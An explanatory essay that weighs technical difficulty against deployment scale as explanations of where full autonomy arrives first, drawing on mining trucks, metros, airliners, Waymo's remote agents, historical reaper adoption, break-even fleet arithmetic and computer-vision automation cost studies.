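# Deployment scale and technical difficulty as explanations of where full autonomy arrives first

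## What full autonomy means, and two explanations of where it comes first

A machine is fully autonomous when no person is assigned to control or watch it, though a few people may look after many such machines together. Full autonomy has arrived unevenly. Trucks with empty cabs haul ore in surface mines, and GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) reports 5,684 haul trucks that run autonomously or are ready to. Some metro trains run with only passengers aboard. Since the 1960s, airliners have been able to land themselves in fog that hides the runway from the crew, yet they still carry two pilots. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, European rules require every jet in commercial service to have two pilots on duty at the controls.

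There are two common explanations for the pattern. One is that machines take over the easiest tasks first, and that flying an airliner for a whole flight is harder than a smooth automatic landing suggests. The other is that automation comes first where its cost can be spread over many machines. Both seem plausible, and they often point to the same industries, so telling them apart takes some care.

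### Operators, supervisors and nobody

A unit is one machine, or one running copy of a program, that would otherwise need its own operator. The operator controls the unit or watches it continuously. A pilot whose autopilot is flying the aircraft is still an operator, because the pilot has to notice when something goes wrong. This is partial automation, in which the machine does part of the task and a person does the rest or checks the machine's work.

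Some operations replace operators with supervisors. Each supervisor oversees several units and steps in when one sends a help request. The number of units per supervisor is the supervision ratio. In other operations, nobody watches live, and people read the logs later or come when something has broken. Full autonomy begins when units no longer have their own operators, whether or not supervisors remain.

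Defined this way, full autonomy depends on staffing, so a very capable machine with a person watching it does not qualify. The rail industry grades its trains on the same principle. *Automated metros*, from the international association of public transport (UITP), bases the grades on which basic functions staff perform and which the system performs. Grade 0 is a tram driven by sight in street traffic. Grade 4, or GoA4, is a train with no operating staff on board, though Intelligent Transport's *Automated Metros* notes that staff in a control centre may still handle emergencies. A line's grade also doesn't reliably indicate who is on the train. Research summarised in Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* suggests that some metros with GoA4 lines still put attendants in the passenger cars.

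### The people behind a driverless car

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, still relies on people to support its driverless cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them. According to Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, a car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request, an agent offers information or suggests a path around an obstacle, and the car decides whether to use it. The agent then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. The company adds that most requests resolve themselves before anyone answers. A senior group within the 70 deals with collisions, the police and towing.

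So the agents are supervisors in the sense above, and arithmetic supports the company on this point. The fleet drives over four million miles a week. Seventy posts, staffed around the clock, come to 11,760 hours a week, or one hour of an agent's time for every 340 miles of driving, so the agents can't be watching every car all the time. These figures don't show how much the cars depend on the agents' help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, records that all seven companies it questioned, including Waymo, refused to say how often their remote staff step in. It also cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car, though able to reject an agent's advice, relied on wrong information from an agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

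Waymo's service removes only the driver's job. Besides the agents, it relies on mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, staff who get the cars ready for passengers, security guards, depot managers, and professional drivers who test the technology. Waymo's letter lists these as jobs created.

The newsletter Planned Obsolescence, edited by Ajeya Cotra, argues that removing all the humans from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100%. Farms have far more machinery than they had in the year 1000, but if nobody could do any farm work, the combine harvesters would sit idle and people would starve. The newsletter guesses that removing the machines instead would cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. Planned Obsolescence calls the point at which a sector could barely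 function without people "adequacy", and suggests that AI research may be close to it. The argument is a thought experiment with no measurements behind it, but it is hard to dispute for farming or for mining, where even a site with fully autonomous trucks can be far from running without people.

### Control, oversight and when a person looks

Removing the operator changes when a person can intervene, and the terms for this are confused. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, try to clarify them by separating control from oversight. Control acts before or during operation to prevent failures. Examples include a software speed limit and a person who can stop the machine. Oversight works at the level of policy or after the fact, mostly to detect failures, repair them and give people reasons to avoid future ones.

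Laws and companies usually use "human oversight" broadly, to mean a person's ability to see what a system is doing and to approve, stop or correct it. This broad sense is convenient for comparing industries, as long as one also asks when the person acts. Someone "in the loop" makes a decision the system needs before it can continue, such as approving an action. Someone "on the loop" monitors the system live and can step in. Someone "after the loop" reviews what the system did.

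Approval in advance is the strictest of these, since the system can't act until a person agrees. But that approval can be a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person to tick a box and were never built to respect that person's judgement. Live monitoring only works if harm develops more slowly than a person can understand and react, which rules it out for something like fuel injection in a car engine. Later review suits mistakes that someone can undo, as when a bank catches a fraud in time to reverse the payment.

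Where no person can act in time, designers have to set limits beforehand. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks on American highways, told Senator Markey that if a truck's request for help goes unanswered, the truck will make a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. Manheim and Homewood briefly mention another reason for such limits, the cost of involving a person at all. The scale explanation is based on that cost.

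### The difficulty explanation

Technical difficulty is how hard it is to make a system perform a task to the required standard without an operator, including in rare cases. According to the difficulty explanation, it determines the order in which tasks lose their operators, because operators stay until a system can do the task without them, however much money removing them would save.

Mining fits the technical-difficulty explanation well. In *Don't Worry, Waymo, You Can Still Catch Up*, Rhishi Pethe argues that mines and farms went driverless before taxis because they solved the problem by changing the road. He points out that haul roads are private and fenced, and that mines have maps of them accurate to the centimetre, while a robotaxi has to share the street with cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers.

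If technical difficulty determines where full autonomy arrives first, then among tasks of similar scale, the easier ones should lose their operators first. For any single task, large and small users should convert at about the same time, soon after the technology works, though small firms are usually slower to adopt.

"Difficulty" covers several things, though, and aviation shows why it helps to separate them. One is the difficulty of normal operation, which is what the system does on an ordinary day. Airliners are far along in automating this. Manufacturers have argued to EASA that existing cockpit automation would already let one pilot fly long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps.

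Rare cases are harder. A Boeing 747-400 can land itself in a crosswind of up to 25 knots, but only up to five knots with one engine out. Rare events can also affect many units at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars stalled at intersections, and according to a city official whom Pethe cites, the cars got in the way of emergency vehicles. A supervision ratio that works on a normal day depends on units needing help at different times, but in a blackout many can need it at once.

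Another difficulty is proving safety, which means showing a regulator that the system meets the standard. EASA studied the manufacturers' proposal to have one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests. It concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this is as safe as having two. The open problems were largely human: how to detect that the lone pilot has collapsed, how groggy the other would be on waking, and who would cross-check decisions. EASA did not find that single-pilot cruise is dangerous, but its conclusion does mean that a machine can be good enough at a task for years before anyone can prove it, and that the operator stays until then.

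It is easy to make the difficulty explanation circular by inferring difficulty from the outcome. Someone might conclude that flying must be hard because airliners still have pilots, or that hauling must have been easy because mines no longer use drivers. Argued this way, the explanation can never be wrong, so it needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the date of automation, such as how many strangers can enter the machine's path or how long the machine has to react.

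### The scale explanation

Deployment scale is the number of units, or of near-identical runs of a task, that share a fixed cost. Fixed costs, such as developing the system, fitting out a site and getting safety approval, do not grow with the number of units. Removing operators saves a wage on every unit but requires a large sum up front. The owner of a hundred trucks can spread that sum across all of them, but the owner of four has too few to recover it and keeps the drivers, even if the work is the same and the technology is for sale.

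A stronger version of the argument is that scale also reduces difficulty. A big fleet runs into rare cases more often, so its engineers learn about them sooner, and fixing them is worth more money. On this view, a task is often hard because nobody has yet had a good enough reason to make it easy.

If deployment scale explains where full autonomy arrives first, large fleets should become fully autonomous first and small ones much later or never, even when the task is identical. A hard task with very many units should sometimes become fully autonomous before an easy task with few. A growing operation should also cut operators even if its task stays the same.

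The effect of scale depends on whether units are counted by site, firm or supplier, because different costs are shared at each level. A control room or a radio network serves one site, so its cost is spread over only the machines there. Equipment does cluster at certain sites. Mining Technology reports that, of almost 300 mines with autonomous, autonomous-ready or remotely controlled equipment, ten hold 30% of it. Other costs fall on the firm, such as writing procedures and negotiating with a supplier. Mining Technology also reports that Heidelberg Materials, a building-materials company, has agreed with the technology firm Pronto AI to automate more than 100 trucks across its sites worldwide. A quarry with a handful of trucks may benefit from belonging to such a group. The supplier bears the cost of the software itself and can spread it over all its customers.

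These levels lead to different expectations. If software is the main expense, a small mine can wait for large mines to pay for its development and then buy the finished product, but if site equipment is the main expense, the small mine still can't afford autonomy, however many trucks the supplier has sold elsewhere. An advocate of the scale explanation who doesn't specify which cost they mean can always find some level at which the numbers look large, which is as bad as inferring difficulty from the outcome.

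Pethe argues that the barriers to adoption are the operating environment, liability, unit economics and operational experience, not raw capability. His economic case for mining rests partly on scale, since the saving repeats on every truck and shift, and partly on the high wages that remote sites have to pay. But a controlled environment and practice with unusual cases both fall under difficulty as defined above, so his list is weaker evidence against the importance of the technology than he suggests. Liability fits neither explanation. In a mine, the company running the trucks is often also the customer, and workplace law already makes it responsible for accidents, whereas on public roads courts and regulators are still working out who is liable. Mines had all of these advantages at once, so their head start over taxis cannot show which one mattered.

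Proving safety also complicates the comparison, because it is both a technical difficulty and a fixed cost, with one approval able to cover every copy of a design. If a proof is missing, the difficulty explanation is that nobody knows how to produce it, while the scale explanation is that somebody could, but the fleet is too small to pay for the work. Single-pilot cruise looks more like a case of difficulty, because EASA wants new cockpit technology and further research before it considers the idea again.

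### Evidence that could separate them

A list of what is driverless today settles little, then. More useful are comparisons in which either the task or the scale stays put.

Haul trucks do much the same work at large and small mines. If small mines keep their drivers for years after large mines have stopped using them, that supports the scale explanation. If both switch to driverless trucks at about the same time, that supports the difficulty explanation. But large mines may also have wider roads, richer owners or more expensive labour, and any of these could produce the same gap.

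A big warehouse can be used to compare jobs of different difficulty at a similar scale. Moving shelves and picking loose objects out of bins happen in the same building, for the same owner, to fill the same orders. If shelf-moving stops needing people long before picking does, scale is a poor explanation of the delay. This comparison works only if the two jobs employ roughly similar numbers of people, because otherwise automating one would save more than automating the other.

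Researchers can also follow one operation as it grows, such as a satellite company that goes from a few spacecraft to thousands. Waymo may become another case. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The cars already have no operators, so the measure to watch is the supervision ratio. If Waymo ends up needing five times as many agents, growth will not have improved that ratio. If the number of agents barely changes, the result will be harder to interpret, because the software will have improved over the same months. Waymo says in its letter that requests for help per mile have already fallen and credits better software, but it gives no figures. Separating the effect of growth from that of software would require a small fleet running the same software, or a period when the fleet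 grew but the software did not change.

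## How fleet size and difficulty enter the cost of removing the operator

Before driverless trucks existed, economists had already worked out why small users keep their workers. Their standard case is the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick followed in 1834. Although the machines were on the market, most American farmers kept cutting by hand until the mid-1850s, when they began buying reapers in large numbers (Rhodes 2016, *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*).

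### The threshold farm

In 1966 the economist Paul David offered an explanation based on farm size. A reaper cost its owner about the same each year whether it cut ten acres or a hundred, but the saving in wages grew with every acre. At some acreage the saving just covered the cost, and David argued that only farms above that threshold would buy. Pomfret (1974), who applied the idea to Ontario in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, writes the threshold as

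threshold acreage = c / (L × w)

where c is the yearly cost of owning a reaper, L is the number of days of labour it saves per acre, and w is the daily wage at harvest. To get c, David multiplied the purchase price by the rate of depreciation plus half the rate of interest. A $130 reaper that lasts ten years, bought at 6% interest, therefore costs $16.90 a year.

For the main grain counties of Illinois, David estimated that the threshold fell from 46.5 acres of grain to 35.1 during the 1850s, because wages rose relative to the price of a reaper. The average farm grew from 25 acres of grain to 30 over the same period. It was still below the threshold at the end of the decade, but the gap had narrowed by about three quarters. David attributed less than a third of that narrowing to the growth of farms.

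Pomfret objected that what matters is how many farms lie above the threshold, not the size of the average farm. A small fall in the threshold can bring in very few farms or a great many, depending on how farm sizes are distributed. Using an approximate distribution for Ontario, he estimated 270 reapers in 1850, 2,283 in 1860 and 30,080 in 1870. The last figure is 18% below the census count, which also included mowers. He had only one firm census figure to check his estimates against, and he had to assume that grain land was distributed among farms in the same way as all farmland. Still, his estimates show the right pattern, with slow growth at first and then a rapid rise.

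Pomfret then estimated the effect of changing one factor at a time. Between 1850 and 1870, larger farms alone would have added 6,401 reapers, while changes in wages and machine prices alone would have added 686, which reverses David's ranking of the two. But the most important cause was a later reaper that raked the cut grain off by itself and so needed one worker instead of two. Pomfret attributes about half of the increase in the 1860s to this self-raking model. He adds that few Ontario farmers would have had a reaper in 1850 even if the model had already existed, because their farms were too small. Better technology and larger scale each had more effect when the other was present, so it is hard to assign either a fixed share of the increase.

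### Farmers who shared

Farmers could share or hire a reaper instead of each buying one. In a random sample from the McCormick company's sales ledgers, Olmstead (1975), *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, found that joint purchases made up 24% of reapers in 1854 and 23% in 1859. Other owners cut their neighbours' fields for pay. One man reported in a manufacturer's catalogue that he had used his machine on his own farm and some fifteen others. In Olmstead's view, the acreage that matters is the total one machine cuts, regardless of who owns the land.

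Twenty years later, *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode 1995) examined much more data on early buyers. It found surprisingly many small farmers among them, along with local markets for reaping services, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold that applies to each farm separately. Ontario may have been different. Pomfret found no record of a rental market there and thought the layout of the farms made it awkward to move machines between them, though he conceded that the case against sharing was far from proven.

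Olmstead also objected to David's assumption that the reaper hardly changed between 1833 and the 1870s. The early machines were crude, heavy and unreliable. McCormick sold two in 1840 and later admitted that they were not very useful. This favours the difficulty explanation, because some of the farmers who waited may have been right that the machine was not yet good enough.

Sharing moves the threshold but doesn't remove it, because each reaper must still harvest enough acres to cover its cost. *Supply Chain Design and Adoption of Indivisible Technology* (Lu, Reardon and Zilberman, 2015) models this formally, with farmers who can buy a machine, rent one or do without. Because renting lets farmers use machines they don't own, large farms can buy machines and hire out the spare capacity, or dealers can buy them and serve farms that are all too small to own one.

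Scale also mattered for hybrid corn, even though farmers could plant seed in any quantity. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region, which was a fixed cost. In *Technology Diffusion*, Stokey (2018) summarises evidence that suppliers entered earlier where the market was denser and where a neighbouring area already had a hybrid, which made research cheaper. Once the seed was on sale, it still spread faster where farms grew more corn. For driverless machines, it is therefore useful to ask which costs a small user can share, and software is easier to share than site equipment.

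### Wages

Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) bases a theory of national growth on how wages affect the decision to mechanise. In his model, producers can do a task by hand or use a method that needs less labour but more capital. The second method is profitable only where wages are high enough, so producers in low-wage countries don't adopt it even though it is available to them. Rich countries therefore mechanise more tasks, which makes them richer still.

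Zeira compares costs per unit of output, so in his model a small firm and a large firm facing the same wage make the same choice. David's threshold for adopting the reaper depends on both the wage and the acreage. A threshold for driverless machines must also include the wage and the scale of operation, plus a few terms that David's leaves out because a reaper always had someone working it.

### The break-even fleet

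The break-even fleet is the smallest number of units at which removing the operators pays. To find it, put everything on a yearly basis and compare a fleet of N units with and without operators. Each unit without an operator brings two benefits:

- w, the cost of its operator, including every shift if the machine runs day and night;
- g, the gain from longer running, since the machine no longer stops for breaks and shift changes.

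Against these stand three costs per unit:

- s, the supervision that remains;
- k, the extra equipment, such as sensors and computers, with its upkeep;
- e, the extra expected losses from accidents, damage and stoppages, which can be negative if the machine is safer than a person.

Finally there is F, the yearly share of the fixed costs of development, site infrastructure and safety approval. Removing the operators brings in N × (w + g) and costs F + N × (s + k + e). The two are equal when

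N* = F / (w + g − s − k − e)

and N* is the break-even fleet. The expression in brackets is the margin, or what each unit contributes towards the fixed cost. Scale enters only by spreading F over more units. Difficulty enters in several places, because a harder task costs more to develop and prove safe (F), leaves more for supervisors to do (s) and goes wrong more often or more expensively (e). If the margin is zero or negative, no fleet is large enough, since every added unit fails to help or makes the loss bigger.

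In the following illustrative figures, g and e are zero, the equipment cost stays at $200,000, and the operator's cost stays at $600,000 per unit, roughly what it might take to staff one machine around the clock with well-paid workers.

| Task | Supervision per unit (s) | Fixed cost (F) | Margin per unit | Break-even fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | $100,000 | $6 million | $300,000 | 20 |
| Harder | $250,000 | $9 million | $150,000 | 60 |
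| Hardest | $400,000 | not relevant | $0 | none |

Owners of 40 units would automate the easy task and keep operators on the harder one, which owners of 80 units would automate. Someone who looked only at the owners of 40 units would correctly attribute the difference between the tasks to difficulty, while someone who compared the two groups of owners on the harder task would correctly attribute the difference between them to scale.

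The two effects of difficulty also multiply. Raising the fixed cost from $6 million to $9 million would alone increase the break-even fleet from 20 units to 30, and raising supervision to $250,000 would alone increase it to 40. Together they increase it to 60. The break-even fleet grows very fast as the margin approaches zero. With supervision at $390,000 and a fixed cost of $6 million, it reaches 600 units. If no owner has 600, everyone keeps their operators and the task looks impossible to automate, though a modest improvement in the software would make automation worthwhile for ordinary fleets. Cutting supervision to $300,000, for example, would lower the break-even fleet to 60.

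Wages strongly affect the break-even fleet size. If all wages were half as high and the equipment cost the same, the operator would cost $300,000 and supervision on the easy task $50,000. The margin would fall from $300,000 to $50,000, and the break-even fleet would rise from 20 to 120. At large, remote mines, the effect of high wages can therefore be mistaken for an effect of scale.

A supplier can also change who bears the fixed cost. Suppose that $4 million of the $6 million for the easy task is software, and that the supplier offers to charge $100,000 per unit instead. The customer's fixed cost drops to $2 million and the margin to $200,000 per unit, so the break-even fleet falls from 20 to 10. Customers with more than 40 units would do better to pay the lump sum. The supplier now needs enough units across all its customers to recover the development cost. The rental market for the reaper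 worked in the same way. A small site with autonomous machines is therefore not evidence against the scale explanation if their software came from a supplier with thousands of units elsewhere.

### Supervision as a staffing problem

The supervision cost depends on how many units one person can look after, which depends partly on how often the units need help and how long each request takes to handle. Suppose each unit needs help once every two hours on average, and a supervisor takes three minutes to handle each request. Each unit then needs a minute and a half of attention per hour, so a supervisor who was never idle could look after 40 units. In general, the highest possible supervision ratio is one divided by the product of the request rate and the handling time. Software that halves the number of requests doubles this maximum.

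Nobody can staff a control room that tightly, because requests come at random and several sometimes arrive together. If a company wants no more than one request in ten to wait for a free supervisor, Erlang C, the standard formula for staffing call centres, gives 2 supervisors for 10 units, 3 for 40 and 16 for 400. That is 5, 13 and 25 units per supervisor for the same machines doing the same work. A large fleet pools its supervisors, so a burst of requests from some units falls in a quiet spell for others, and each supervisor can be busy for more of the shift.

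Scale therefore spreads F and also lowers s, which the simple formula leaves out. But however large the fleet grows, pooling can't raise the ratio of units to supervisors above 40 until the units need less help, and most of the gain comes early. A company that grows from 10 units to 400 gets five times as many units per supervisor, while growing beyond 400 can add at most another 60%.

These ratios determine the supervision cost per unit in the worked example. If a supervisor's post costs as much to fill as an operator's, supervision costs $100,000 per unit with six units per supervisor and $250,000 with 2.4. With three units for every two supervisors, it costs $400,000 per unit, and removing the operators does not pay even though a third of the posts are gone.

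Research on robots produced a similar formula. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich used the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can manage. It depends on how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance drops too far, and how long it takes to put the robot right again. Fan-out is the sum of these two times divided by the second. A robot that runs well for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention gives a fan-out of ten.

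That figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that the person turns to each robot at the right moment. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that drones spend waiting for their supervisor. Some of the waiting came from queues, but most came from the supervisor losing track and not noticing that a drone needed attention. Including waiting time considerably reduced the predicted number of drones per person. Machines that detect their own problems and request help, as Waymo's cars do, avoid some of this delay. The supervisor still needs time to understand the situation after a request arrives, and that time should be counted as handling time.

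The call-centre calculation does not cover events like the San Francisco power cut. If all 400 units in the example stopped at once, the 16 supervisors would need 75 minutes to attend to them all. A company can hire more people for such days, which raises s, or design the machines to wait safely without help, which raises F. The company may do neither if a stopped machine only causes a delay, but a regulator may require one or the other if it blocks an ambulance.

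### Evidence from many runs

Expected losses are the hardest term to estimate in advance, because the failures that matter most are rare. Scale helps here too, because more runs provide more evidence. If each run has the same small chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n runs without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 such runs, the rate is probably below one in a thousand, though the runs alone can't show whether it is far lower.

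In the break-even formula, this becomes a question of time. If a machine makes 10,000 runs a year and one serious failure costs $10 million, the owner needs a failure rate below one in two million to keep expected losses below $50,000 per unit per year. Being confident of that rate takes six million runs without a serious failure, or 600 machine-years. A fleet of 600 can complete those runs in a year, but a fleet of 20, which was large enough to pay for itself in the easy example, would take 30 years. The smaller fleet's owner therefore has to rely on someone else's record or on a different kind of proof.

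Evidence from other sites or earlier software counts only if the runs are similar. Three million trips on a private haul road are weak evidence of how a vehicle will perform on a public street, and new software may fail in ways that the old version did not. The relevant count is therefore the number of near-identical runs, which can be much smaller than the supplier's total. Even in a large industry, this evidence accumulates slowly for a task that varies a lot from site to site. A single failure in n runs also raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The same calculation applies to a company that wants to stop reviewing what an AI agent does, with the agent's past actions as the runs.

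### Where break-even models fall short

Small changes in the inputs can change the threshold substantially. In *The Diffusion of the Reaper*, Olmstead (1979) reports that correcting two of the numbers behind David's threshold raises it by about 93%. (He had first said that it more than doubled, but a critic found the error.) In David's formula, a reaper's annual cost is 13% of its price if it lasts ten years and interest is 6%, but 25% if it lasts five years and interest is 10%. The inputs for driverless fleets are less certain because companies seldom publish what they spend on development or supervision, though researchers have attempted such estimates for computer vision. Choosing these inputs after seeing which fleets converted would make the formula circular.

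The formula also treats difficulty as fixed, but companies can pay to reduce it. Suppose a fleet owner can spend $6 million a year on a system that needs $250,000 of supervision per unit, or $15 million on a better one that needs $100,000. With the other figures as before, the first system breaks even at 40 units, and the better one becomes less expensive overall above 60. An owner of 100 units would choose the better system and need much less supervision per unit. To an outsider, the large fleet would seem to have the easier task. This is the strong version of the scale argument, and a break-even calculation with fixed terms can't test it.

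The formula also fails when nobody knows how to do something at any price. Single-pilot cruise, for example, has not yet been proven safe, so there is no sound basis for estimating its fixed cost, F. Setting F to infinity only restates the difficulty explanation.

Owners may wait even when removing operators would be profitable. Pomfret points out that the reaper replaced a method that used no capital, so farmers had no old machines to wear out first. A mine with new manned trucks has to count the cost of retrofitting them or scrapping them early. The formula gives the date when conversion becomes worthwhile, but the actual date depends on when the old equipment needs replacing, union agreements, the law, and whether the owner expects a better system next year.

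Finally, mechanisation can itself make operations larger. Olmstead quotes an 1862 report that farmers with reapers could sow more because they no longer had to worry about finding extra hands at harvest. Similarly, a mine with a hundred driverless trucks may have automated because it had a hundred trucks, or it may have bought the last forty because it no longer needed to find drivers for them. A test of the scale explanation should therefore use the fleet size the owner had, or was already planning, before automating.

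## Estimates of which vision tasks would pay at which scale

Two linked studies by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, IBM and elsewhere apply this kind of break-even calculation to computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. They take just over 400 visual tasks from American jobs, such as reading X-rays and checking baggage, and estimate which ones an employer would save money by automating. They vary both the difficulty of the task and the number of workers whose pay a system could save. These estimates do not show what firms actually did.

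### A bakery with five bakers

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, January 2024) uses a small bakery as an example. Its bakers check ingredients for spoilage, which takes an estimated 6% of their work, based on federal occupational data. With five bakers earning $48,000 each, these checks cost the bakery about $14,000 a year. A camera and a trained model could do the job, but the paper estimates that the engineering would cost $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Over a five-year life, with future costs discounted at 5%, that comes to about $630,000 a year, roughly what a company with 220 bakers would spend on the checks.

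The study repeated the comparison for 414 tasks and for firms of every size, and found that 23% of the pay for vision tasks goes to work that firms could profitably automate. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, adds that even an employer of more than a million people would not find it worthwhile to automate the last 15%. But if one system did a task for everyone in the country, the share worth automating would rise from 23% to 88%.

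Actual adoption is loosely consistent with the model. Svanberg and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 6% of American firms used AI-related technologies, but those firms employed 18% of workers. This is weak support, because large firms differ from small ones in many other ways.

### The cost of accuracy

The 2024 model only considered replacing people completely on a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, extended it so that an employer can choose how accurate to make the system and keep people for whatever it can't do. The cost of a task is then

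total cost = labour cost × (1 − δ × r) + AI cost

where labour cost is what the employer would pay people to do the whole task, δ is the share of the task that is visual, and r is the share of that visual work the system takes over. If r is 1, the paper calls the result full automation. If r is between 0 and 1, it is partial automation. The AI cost is

AI cost = engineering + m × (data + training + running)

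where m is the number of separate judgements in the task. Inspecting a light truck takes about 20, including whether the oil is low and whether there is enough washer fluid, and the authors assume a separate vision model for each. Engineering costs the same for every task, $3.49 million over five years. Data and training cost more as the required accuracy rises.

To find out how accurate a system has to be, the researchers asked 3,778 people familiar with the work, across 263 occupations, how often workers make mistakes and how often someone guessing blindfolded would. They used GPT-4o to estimate how many judgements each of 420 tasks involves and how many possible answers each judgement has, and checked its estimates by hand. To find out what accuracy costs, they fine-tuned a model already trained on general images, training it further on examples of a particular task. They tried 80 combinations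 of data, model size and number of categories, and recorded 4,000 results.

The experiments showed steeply diminishing returns to training, so each further improvement in accuracy costs more than the last. For a yes-or-no judgement, halving the part of the model's uncertainty that comes from too little training is estimated to take almost six times as many training steps, and halving it again to take 32 times the original number.

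The model also needs to turn accuracy into hours of labour, and for this it uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose an inspector sorts parts into eight equally common types. Identifying a part takes three yes-or-no questions, since each answer halves the possibilities. If an AI system narrows the choice to two types, it has answered two of the three questions, so the model credits it with two thirds of the work. In general,

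r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

where H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the system has looked, and H_required is what remains after a typical worker has finished, since people make mistakes too. Once the system matches the typical worker, r is 1 and improves no further.

The main support for this step is psychologists' finding that people's reaction times rise in proportion to the entropy of a choice. This is less convincing for skilled work. A radiologist who receives a shortlist of two diagnoses still has to open the scan, and may not trust the list. Li and colleagues cite a field experiment in which giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not always make their diagnoses more accurate. If people save less time than the formula implies, partial automation is worth less than the model estimates.

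### What sharing a system does

Convex costs mean that scale affects how much of a task an employer automates, as well as whether it automates. Suppose that a system able to take over 90% of a visual task costs $2 million a year, and one able to take over all of it costs $5 million. An employer that spends $1 million a year on the task should keep its workers. One that spends $10 million should automate partially, because it saves $7 million with the partial system and only $5 million with the full one. One that spends $100 million should automate fully, because it saves $95 million with the full system and $88 million with the partial one. Full automation becomes the better choice when annual spending on the task exceeds $30 million, because automating the last 10% then saves more than the extra $3 million it costs.

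By the study's estimates, when each firm has to build its own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the work that computer vision could technically do, measured by pay. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms automate nothing, because most firms are small. The total rises to 96.7% if all the firms in an industry group share one system per task, and to 99.6% if the whole economy does.

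Over the same range, full automation rises from 2.4% of the pay when firms build alone to 95.8% when everyone shares, which leaves under four percentage points for partial automation. Partial automation's share of all automation therefore falls from 78% to about 4%.

Li and colleagues describe the economy-wide case as an upper bound, and there are good reasons to expect much less. The calculation treats nearly all fixed costs as the supplier's, so the country pays for engineering only once per task. It adds nothing for installing cameras at each site, connecting the system to each firm's software or persuading the firm to buy it. Svanberg and colleagues also doubt that one system could always serve a whole industry. Software that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, and firms may refuse to share the data that a common system needs.

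The engineering cost figure is also weak. Both studies take it from a single IBM project that forecast demand and did not involve vision. The 2026 study adjusts it for inflation. Most of the effect of scale comes from spreading this one cost over more workers, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because any large fixed cost would produce it.

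### What difficulty does

The fine-tuning experiments also show how difficulty limits the work a system can take over at a fixed scale. The table gives r for judgements with different numbers of possible answers. The larger training budget has four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times the size, which requires about 100 times the computation.

| Possible answers | Work taken over, small training budget | Work taken over, larger training budget |
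|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 69.5% | 89.4% |
| 500 | 35.1% | 75.1% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 63.6% |

Li and colleagues label these budgets "small scale" and "medium scale", referring to the scale of training, not the number of users. The share rises slightly between two answers and ten because people also take longer over harder choices, so there is more work to save. Beyond ten answers, the system's falling accuracy outweighs this effect. A bigger budget helps most on hard tasks, which supports the idea that large users can afford to make a task easier.

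A task with many judgements is harder still, because errors add up. If workers get a 20-part inspection wrong 5% of the time, a system must get each part wrong no more than about 0.25% of the time to match them.

In the model, zoologists identify an animal's species by making one judgement with about 260 possible answers, and count plant and wildlife populations by making ten judgements with about 250 answers each. If firms in each industry group share systems, automation replaces 72% of the time zoologists spend identifying species but only 12% of the time they spend counting populations. The two tasks take up similar amounts of working time, so scale can't explain much of the difference, though counting populations may also involve more work that isn't visual.

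Airport security screeners are at the other extreme. Their visual tasks have at most 15 possible answers per judgement and take up 24.4% of their time, and full automation is worthwhile for nearly all of that. About three quarters of their work would remain, so "full automation" in this model, which refers to a task rather than a job or a machine, can still leave an operator in place.

Scale affects the study's totals much more than difficulty does, partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. The 2024 study left out tasks, such as piloting aircraft and driving ground vehicles, that needed prohibitively complex supporting systems. The 2026 study uses the same list of tasks, so both calculations exclude much of the work where difficulty would be most likely to keep an operator in place.

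### Why 23% became 10.8%

The newer estimate for firms building alone is less than half the older one. The studies measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't mean that automation became less attractive in two years. Neither paper reconciles the estimates, but comparing their methods explains much of the difference.

The 2024 study set its accuracy target at the highest error rate a qualified worker could have. The 2026 study used the typical error rate, which is harder for a machine to match. It also assumed that firms retrain their systems six times a year instead of once, build a separate model for each judgement, and save only the visual part of a task. All of these changes make automation less attractive. Allowing partial automation makes it more attractive, but evidently not enough to offset them. In the 2024 study's own tests, changing the required accuracy mattered more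 than changing most other assumptions, so the stricter target probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates.

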